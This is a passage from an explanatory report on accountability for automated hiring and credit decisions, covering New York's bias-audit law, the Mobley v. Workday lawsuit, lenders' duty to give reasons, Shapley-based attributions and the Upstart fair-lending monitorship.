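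The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In October 2026 he stressed the need to enforce existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

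New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department is better equipped than it was during the Comptroller's audit, but the clearest test of its enforcement will be whether it investigates employers that have published nothing.

### Notice instead of audits in later laws

Illinois and Connecticut have since regulated hiring tools without requiring independent audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes both laws.

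| | New York City | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit** | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| **Notice that a tool is in use** | Required | Required | Required, with details of the tool and its data |
| **Discrimination** | Left to other laws | Bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect | Using a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| **Start date** | July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2027 |

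Connecticut based its framework partly on New York's law but chose disclosure over audits. Its broader definition covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer that avoids New York's law by reducing a score's weight might still be covered in Connecticut.

Earlier versions of the Connecticut bill included a duty to tell people the core reasons for an adverse decision, but lawmakers removed it. That duty would have been much harder to meet with a learned model than with a scorecard. The remaining duties, such as naming the tool and listing its categories of data, are about equally easy to meet with either.

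Connecticut gives employers a reason to test their tools, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. But employers can choose their own tests and keep the results private unless they want to use them in court. In New York, by contrast, a published audit can create legal risk.

Illinois bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Deleting the postcode, like deleting other proxies, would not be enough, because a learned model could infer where applicants live from their schools and past employers. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its draft rules on how employers must give notice.

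### What the Workday lawsuit has revealed

Lawsuits can produce evidence that audit laws don't, because a court can order a company to hand over data and documents. The best-known test of this is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that the tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age and disability, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects.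 Workday denies wrongdoing and says employers control how they sort and reject applicants.

Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the applicants argue that this could have indicated his race. A learned model could give lower scores to CVs that list the college without anyone deciding that it should. An expert with black-box access could test whether a model does this by changing only the college on a CV.

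On 29 May 2026 the court refused to order disclosure of two kinds of evidence that would have been especially useful. The first was Workday's own bias testing. Attorney-client privilege protected this material because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The law firm Houston Harbaugh says the protection covers the testing code and results as well as the data.

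The second was data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court found that Workday did not control this data because its contract says that each employer owns its own data. The applicants could ask the employers for it, using a customer list that Workday had given them in October 2025, but they might have to make hundreds of requests.

The court ordered Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had submitted to federal agencies. These may show whom Workday employs, but they don't cover its software's recommendations to other companies. Workday also had to produce historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The court apparently distinguished the original records from the datasets that lawyers had put together for testing.

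Privilege and customer contracts would have blocked the same evidence if Workday had used a hand-written scorecard. Under the privilege ruling, a company might be able to avoid publishing bad results by testing a tool privately through its lawyers, then commissioning a public audit only if the results looked good. There is no evidence that Workday did this, but New York's law does not appear to prevent it.

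Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026, describe three features of the tools. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each employer decides which to switch on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An auditor who tested one feature would therefore learn little about the others.

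More than 15,000 people have joined the age-related part of the case. They must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Their difficulty resembles null compliance, because applicants usually can't tell whether a tool assessed them. A notice like the one New York requires could have helped them prove that a tool was used on them.

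Workday also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data it disclosed contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not ruled on these arguments. If Workday's description is right, more than three years of litigation have not produced the data needed for even a simple comparison of older and younger applicants.

Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the software was biased. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, so about 92% of applications led to no offer. Comparing the success rates of different groups of applicants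 at the two sets of employers would be more informative, although the employers may differ in other ways.

The case has established a possible way to hold vendors responsible, whereas New York's audit law places its duties on employers. In June 2026 the court allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, according to Maatman and colleagues' article *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a group is due on 9 March 2027. So far, the public knows more about how Workday's tools are sold and configured than about whether they discriminate.

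### Has the law changed what companies do?

Local Law 144's defenders can point out that companies now measure bias that many of them might otherwise have ignored. *Null Compliance* counted 19 audit reports within a month of the law taking effect, including five from software vendors, which the law did not require to publish anything. Eightfold still commissions audits of its matching model and publishes the results. A company that keeps poor audit results private has still learned about the problem and may fix it.

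This is fairly good evidence that the law created demand for bias audits. It is weaker evidence that vendors began testing because of the law, since some may already have tested privately. The published audits also don't show whether vendors changed their models in response to the results.

There is even less evidence that employers dropped tools. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. The employer that removed its unfavourable report may have done the same, but it never replied to the researchers.

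Dropping a tool doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the people who replace it may be more biased. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions made without a tool, so applicants can't compare those decisions with the tool's. The researchers recommend requiring employers to publish those ratios too.

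## Can lenders give accurate reasons for a learned model's decision?

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whatever kind of model they use, whereas New York's hiring law lets an employer reject someone without saying why. A lender with a learned model can usually calculate which inputs counted most against an applicant, but the answer depends on whom it compares the applicant with, as it would with a paper scorecard. With learned representations, the input that mattered may also have no name the applicant would recognise.

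### What a lender must tell a declined applicant

The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which regulators implemented through a rule called Regulation B. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the duty's purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and the reasons help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

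A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say the applicant missed the qualifying score, according to the rule text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes its official interpretation. *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a principal reason just because it would puzzle the applicant. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must say so. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

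The notice can still be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to disclose that it relied on outside information, such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

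### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In the first, the CFPB (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in its summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too opaque to identify the reasons.

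The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), barred lenders from ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if it failed to identify the real reason accurately and specifically. In one of the circular's examples, repeated by the law firm BH Law PLLC, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession. A learned model could infer a profession from bank transactions without a field for it, so a lender might not notice that it had chosen the wrong reason.

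Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It gave these reasons for the whole list and identified no error specific to the two circulars. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026, and Shanklin and colleagues also described them as withdrawn that November.

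The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the elimination of disparate impact among the changes that took effect on 21 July. The amendments did not change the notice requirements, so a lender that gives inaccurate reasons is still breaking the law, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue it.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This duty differs from giving reasons, because a bank can hand over two years of transactions without understanding how its model uses them. The customer could find a wrong entry but would not learn which entries affected the decision.

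The advocacy group Better Markets wants guaranteed explanations for every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Lenders already owe applicants specific reasons, but applicants cannot check those reasons against the model, so the audits would add more than the guaranteed explanations.

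### Choosing someone to compare the applicant with

Feature attribution, a common way to find the reasons, divides the difference between two applicants' scores among the model's input features. The lender therefore first chooses a reference applicant, real or invented, to compare with the one it declined.

Suppose a lender uses this score and approves anyone who reaches 100:

score = 2 × income in thousands + 5 × years of credit history

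An applicant with an income of 30 and two years of history scores 70. The lender could compare this person with the average applicant, or with a typical applicant who barely passed.

| | Income | Years of history | Score | Shortfall due to income | Shortfall due to history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined applicant** | 30 | 2 | 70 | | |
| **Average applicant** | 40 | 3 | 95 | 20 | 5 |
| **Typical approved applicant** | 32 | 8 | 104 | 4 | 30 |

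The main reason for the decision is income if the lender compares the person with the average applicant, but credit history if it compares them with the approved applicant. Both calculations are correct, and the CFPB's interpretation allows a lender to use the averages of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

Comparing with an approved applicant seems better here, since the average applicant would also have been declined. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the approval threshold for a similar reason. They think the notice should show where an applicant fell short of qualifying. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that a common practice is to use a reference with values at or near the maximum. They also describe using the nearest profile that would pass,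 or the nearest one the applicant could reach by changing only the factors within their control.

A lender could use this freedom to avoid giving an awkward reason, by trying several references and keeping the one that produced the most innocuous notice. To rule this out, an auditor needs to know which reference the lender uses, when the lender chose it and whether the lender uses it for everyone. The auditor doesn't need access to the inside of a learned model to find this out.

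### Dividing the score when factors interact

In the example above, each factor adds its own points, but in many learned models the effect of one factor depends on another. High use of a credit card might count heavily against an applicant with a new credit file but only slightly against one with 20 years of regular payments. An attribution method then has to divide the joint effect between card use and the length of the payment record.

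Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, adapted a solution that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the reference applicant's values for every factor.
2. Replace them one at a time with the declined applicant's values, and record how much each replacement changes the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement.
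4. Average the changes recorded for each factor.

In symbols, the share of factor *k* is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *k*. *f*(*S*) is the score of a profile that has the declined applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score.

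The lender has to score 2⁶ = 64 profiles for six factors, but would have to score 2³⁰⁰ for the 300 entries of an embedding. Software therefore has to approximate the answer for the embedding, which adds another source of error.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example where the exact calculation may still produce an unhelpful notice. A model measures risk in log-odds, a scale where higher numbers mean default is more likely. A short credit history and high card use add 4 to the risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

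| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed payments** | 3 | 3 |
| **Recent inquiries** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Short credit history** | 2 | 4 |
| **High card use** | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would reduce the risk more. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

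Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose the model adds 4 points if an applicant has a short history, high card use, or both, and this applicant has both. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for both factors, although together they account for the 4 points. Regulation B doesn't specify how to treat such cases. A hand-written rule that turned down applicants with both problems would raise the same difficulty, but learned models tend to contain many more interactions between factors, which nobody chose.

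### How accurate are the reasons?

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford published the best-known early test in 2022. They tested whether open-source explanation tools and tools from seven technology companies could identify the features behind a model's credit refusals. Some did this reliably even for complex models, but none was best at every task.

A more recent experiment separates two possible sources of error. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, invented a population of borrowers, so they knew the true formula for each person's risk. In each of five runs, they generated 300,000 credit files and trained a model made of many small decision trees. They then declined the riskiest 20% and calculated Shapley shares for 400 declined applicants, comparing each with 50 who had barely passed.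 The inputs were ordinary credit facts, grouped into six categories such as missed payments and card borrowing.

The trained model and the true formula produced the same leading reason for 93.2% of applicants, so errors in what the model had learned rarely changed that reason on this test. The leading reason changed much more often, for 32%, when Sudjianto and Burakov compared the declined person with the barely passing applicants the model treated as most similar, instead of a random sample of barely passing applicants.

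For example, one applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of their card limit.

| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Their average card use** | 53% | 27% |
| **Share who had missed payments** | 54% | 100% |
| **Risk attributed to missed payments** | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| **Risk attributed to card borrowing** | −0.07 | 1.14 |

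Everyone in the second group had missed payments too, so missed payments explained less of the difference and card borrowing explained more. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Both groups were applicants at or just above the passing mark, so a lender following the CFPB's first suggested method could get either answer.

The same applicant's case shows another weakness of short notices. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the second-largest reason was the age of the credit file, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a young file lowered the risk for heavy card users, and the attribution correctly reflected this. But a lender can write "length of credit history" without saying whether the history was too long or too short, and the applicant would almost certainly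 conclude that 24 years was too short.

Researchers also disagree about what an accurate explanation is. One common measure, sufficiency, is whether the model gives the same prediction when only the factors named in the explanation are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, is how far the prediction moves when those factors are removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on how well attributions predict small changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

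In the earlier example where a short history or high card use alone is enough for the 4-point penalty, an explanation that names only card use scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. In the example where the penalty requires both, the same explanation fails on sufficiency but scores perfectly on comprehensiveness. A vendor's claim that its reasons are "95% accurate" therefore means little unless the vendor states which measure it used.

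### Reasons from an embedding

All of these tests used inputs with names. If a lender instead uses an embedding of bank transactions, the input that contributed most to a refusal may be something like dimension 212, which would mean nothing to the applicant.

Dimension 212 may not even be the reason in any useful sense. For example, an embedding might have two entries that a model adds to get a score. If an applicant falls short of the reference by 3 on the first entry and 1 on the second, the first accounts for three quarters of the gap. Rotating the embedding and its weights together by 45 degrees leaves the gap at 4, but the first entry now accounts for all of it. Two models that give every applicant the same score can therefore produce different attributions. This can't happen with income and years of history, because those inputs mean something before the model uses them.

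The lender could skip the embedding and attribute the score to the transactions themselves, but it would then have to decide what to replace them with. Sudjianto and Burakov kept card limit, balance and use together when they swapped values, since changing one alone would describe an impossible account. A transaction history has many more such links. If the lender removes the salary payments and keeps the spending, the model will score a customer unlike any in its training data, and the lender may learn little about how it scores real customers.

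A single transaction usually matters little, so the lender would also have to group transactions under headings such as "overdrafts" or "gambling". The grouping affects the result because a group's Shapley share is not necessarily the sum of its members' shares.

The remaining option is to look for a property that people can name and that correlates with the embedding. Suppose customers who score badly on the embedding tend to have irregular income, so the lender writes "irregular income" in its notices. The network may instead be responding to late-night spending, which correlates with irregular income because shift workers tend to have both. The stated reason would be wrong for a shift worker with a steady wage. The lender could test its label by altering the pay dates in a sample of histories and checking whether the scores change. If the scores barely change, the label is wrong, but even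 a larger change wouldn't rule out other reasons for the score.

Fluent writing can hide this guesswork. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a refusal to an applicant from a public German dataset. It gave the 48-month repayment period as the main reason and noted that approved applicants averaged about 18 months. The text scored 100% for correctly reporting the values, directions and ranking of the attributed factors, but that score doesn't show that the attributions were the right reasons. The language model had also been given inputs that already had names, whereas it would have had to supply the meaning of dimension 212 itself.

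Readers can also infer more from an explanation than it supports. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a user study in which people saw a chart of what had contributed to a fictional applicant's credit score of 31. They judged whether the chart alone could answer certain questions, including some about what the applicant should change. An attribution chart often can't answer those, as the example with the 4-point penalty shows.

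### Should lenders use only models that people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, as credit files do.

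This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. It is weaker against an exact Shapley calculation, which uses the model itself and correctly answers a narrow question about two applicants. A lender with an interpretable model still has to choose the second applicant. The two-factor score above is interpretable, and it still gave two different main reasons depending on that choice.

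Defenders of more complex models reply that simple ones miss important differences between borrowers. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a conventional scorecard assigns the same value to using 85% of a card's limit whether the borrower has a spotless 15-year credit history or a two-year history with recent missed payments. The regression behind the scorecard takes the other factors into account, but it doesn't adjust the value of 85% use for each person. A model that makes this distinction might approve some people whom a scorecard would refuse.

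Lenders can also keep a learned model but restrict how it uses its inputs. In their case study, Nair and colleagues used a monotone neural network, whose predicted risk can move in only one direction as a given factor increases. If a lender imposed this on credit history, a longer history could never raise an applicant's predicted risk, so the applicant with the 24-year-old account could not have received the misleading notice. The restriction requires named inputs, because nobody can say whether a higher value of dimension 212 should raise or lower risk.

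There is a good case for readable models with ordinary credit files, because the lender gives up little and an auditor can check the reasons directly. The choice is harder with bank transactions. A lender could calculate named features from them, such as the number of overdrafts in the past six months, but would lose whatever else the embedding captured. It should at least measure that loss before deciding it needs an input it can't explain.

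### What applicants in the EU can demand

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified what the General Data Protection Regulation's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" means for credit.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

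The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have owed them one and the lender would not have had the information to give one. How much influence counts as "draws strongly" is still open to argument. New York employers can avoid the city's audit by giving a score less weight, and a European lender might try something similar.

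The second ruling, in February 2025, involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court decided that a person in this position can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this requirement, so publishing a network's weights would not be enough.

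A company may not refuse merely because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected national rules that would automatically exclude access to trade secrets. An applicant may have to wait a long time for information that a US lender would have to send within weeks, but the authority or court sees the details and can check the company's account, which does not happen with a US notice.

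The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This suits learned models, because the company can alter the data and run the model again without interpreting an embedding. A regulator with black-box access could check the answer in the same way. The company would still have to choose which change to report. In the two-factor example, the declined applicant needed 30 more points. Either an income of 45 or eight years of credit history would have been enough alone, so the company could truthfully report only one of them.

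## What have examiners and monitors found inside credit models?

A declined applicant can't test a lender's model, but government examiners can. The lending platform Upstart also let an outside monitor test its model over three years. The examiners and the monitor both found that Black applicants did worse than white applicants. The monitor also found a version of Upstart's model that would have narrowed the gap but been slightly less accurate. Upstart rejected the standard that would have required it to adopt such a model. In 2026 the CFPB deleted the provisions of its credit discrimination rule that had given lenders a legal reason to look for models with smaller gaps.

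### How banks check their own models

From 2011 to 2026, US banks managed "model risk", the danger of bad decisions based on a faulty or misused model, under guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote it jointly. It called for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who had not built a model should question it and have enough influence to get it changed. It also called for outcomes analysis, in which a validator compares predictions with results. If a model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the validator would want to know why. A validator needs the model's documentation, the data behind it and records of how its loans turned out. Insurers and financial technology companies also based their policies on SR 11-7, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a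 trade blog.

Federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version still covers "conceptual soundness" (whether a model's design suits its purpose), outcomes analysis, monitoring and models bought from vendors. But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

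The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules that have no statistical basis. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that it still applies to other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a model that learns from past loans to predict default, but not a language model that reads loan applications. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

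They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It had warned that a lender might break the law by keeping a variable when a comparably predictive one would produce a less discriminatory result. Validation alone doesn't address this problem, because a model can predict defaults accurately and still approve far fewer Black applicants than another model with about the same accuracy.

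### What federal examiners found

An examiner has stronger powers than a hired auditor. A lender can't choose its examiner or limit by contract what the examiner sees, and the examiner's agency can tell the lender to change its practices. In January 2025 the CFPB published the results of examinations of credit card and car lenders that used scoring models, some built with machine learning. Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025) quotes the CFPB report's opening warning that there is no "advanced technology" exception to consumer financial law.

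Examiners ran their own statistical analyses of card lenders' decisions and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Some scoring models contributed to these gaps across several card products, according to a summary by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The CFPB directed the lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that would serve the lenders' purposes about as well with a smaller gap between groups. WBK's *CFPB Issues Supervisory Highlights on Advanced Technologies* reports that examiners also found gaps in pricing and weaknesses in lenders' systems for complying with the law.

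This is stronger evidence than a review of lenders' policies, because the examiners analysed actual decisions and traced part of the gap to particular models. However, the CFPB doesn't name the lenders in these reports, so outsiders can't find out whether any of them adopted a better model.

In its report on 2023, the CFPB (2024) wrote that examiners had already assessed whether lenders searched for less discriminatory alternatives. In 2024 the agency resolved three public fair lending cases and referred four matters to the Justice Department, according to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). These numbers are small for a country with thousands of lenders, but they leave out problems that examiners resolved confidentially.

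### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart supplies banks with a machine-learning model that approves and prices consumer loans. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit files. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform charged higher prices to people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students than to similar people who had studied elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. Democratic senators then questioned the company, and a review published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office noted that federal and state regulators had long warned about judging borrowers by their school.

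Before any outside testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated it like a college outside this category whose graduates earned 10% more than the average there. Nobody has published a test of whether these changes narrowed the gaps.

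In December 2020 Upstart signed a contract with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The contract appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as monitor. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) protected the monitor better than platform auditors are protected in the EU. Upstart paid the monitor up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause stated in writing, whereas X was free to replace a critical auditor after one round. The contract also ruled out lawyer-client privilege between Upstart and the monitor, so Upstart could not use that privilege to withhold the tests. Workday was able to keep its bias testing from job applicants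 on that ground.

In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over credit discrimination during the agreement. They also promised not to publicly disparage the CFPB's "no-action letter" to Upstart, an assurance that the regulator does not intend to act against a product. The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific results on any test.

### What the monitor could see

Relman Colfax published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The November 2021 and September 2022 reports contain most of the technical findings, and the final report, from March 2024, explains how the work ended.

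Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default and how likely they are to repay early, which would reduce the interest the lender earns. Other software then converts the predictions into an interest rate. If that rate is higher than any eligible bank on the platform allows, the applicant is turned down.

The monitor received data on individual loans and a list of the variables available to the model. Upstart did not have to hand over source code or details of its algorithms beyond what the monitor judged necessary for its tests. The monitor built a copy of the model and experimented on it, then retrained promising alternatives in Upstart's own system to check that the results held. Its first tests for racial proxies used generic labels in place of the variables' real names.

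Lenders outside the mortgage market seldom know applicants' race, so the monitor relied on estimates that Upstart supplied, based on each person's surname and where they lived. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. This method let the monitor include nearly everyone in its ratios, but it introduced some error. New York City forbids this kind of inference in hiring audits.

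### The approval gap

Relman Colfax calculated approval ratios much like New York's impact ratios, but it always compared racial groups with non-Hispanic white applicants, not with the group that had the highest rate. It treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for alternatives. It said it did not use the four-fifths benchmark from employment law because engineers can predict how changing an automated model will affect its decisions, while the effects of changing a hiring test are harder to predict.

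The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021, and the monitor found the same problem in data from late 2021 and early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above the threshold. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search.

The monitor had left out applicants who failed the minimum requirements of every bank on the platform, so it could attribute the gap to Upstart's model rather than the banks' rules. But it did not treat the gap alone as a legal violation, and it said such gaps were common in other credit models it had seen. Upstart replied similarly, calling the gap "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

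The gap also depends on how a bank uses the model. A bank with a low maximum interest rate rejects more high-risk applicants, so a difference in predicted risk becomes a difference in approvals. A bank that allows higher rates approves more of these applicants and charges them more. The monitor used the bank with the highest maximum rate for its 2021 analysis, so approval gaps may have been wider at banks with lower maximums.

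### The search for proxies

The monitor looked for proxies by trying to predict borrowers' race, sex and age from Upstart's variables. It compared the predictions of two kinds of statistical model with random guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of a group and mislabels fewer other people as members.

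| | Random guess | Linear model | Model built from decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race and national origin** | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| **Sex** | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| **Aged 62 or over** | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax concluded that the variables were weak predictors of race and sex. The conclusion is more convincing for race. No single variable stood out, but the score for sex rose by about 0.10, and the monitor set no threshold for how large a rise would be a concern.

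The variables, which included the year of an applicant's most recent degree, predicted age well. The monitor then retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the most revealing variables. Removing those variables made a small difference within the age groups. It should have made none if they had helped only by separating old from young, so the monitor concluded that they were not acting solely as proxies for age. Upstart already capped such variables, for example by treating all degrees earned before a certain year alike. It put this practice into a written policy and tightened the policy on the monitor's advice.

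These tests could not show what the model did with combinations of variables. Suppose that half the people in group A and half the people in group B rent their homes, and the rest own them. In group A only the renters have a store card, and in group B only the homeowners do. A lender couldn't infer a person's group from housing status or card ownership alone, but could identify it every time from the two together. A machine-learning model can form such a combination during training.

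Relman Colfax wrote that it could not rule out proxies of this kind and suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of one that people could interpret. The decision-tree test is partly reassuring, because decision trees can also form combinations and still predicted race poorly. But they would not necessarily form the same combinations as Upstart's model. The learned representation limited what the monitor could conclude, because the monitor could not list every combination the model used, as a reader of a hand-written scorecard could.

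### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Under disparate impact theory, a gap in outcomes raises the questions of whether the model serves a legitimate business need and whether an alternative would serve that need with a smaller gap. The monitor assumed that Upstart could show a business need and focused on alternatives.

An invented example shows why the last question is difficult. A lender's current model, A, approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. An alternative, B, approves 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90. The lender tests both models on the same five batches of past loans and records how often each correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid.

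| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| **Model B** | 90.5% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

With model B, the lender makes one more mistake per 1,000 loans than with model A, and approves 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. The lender can argue that A is better because it is more accurate in every batch. A critic can answer that A's accuracy varies by 0.8 percentage points between batches, so the lender was already prepared to accept results worse than B's average.

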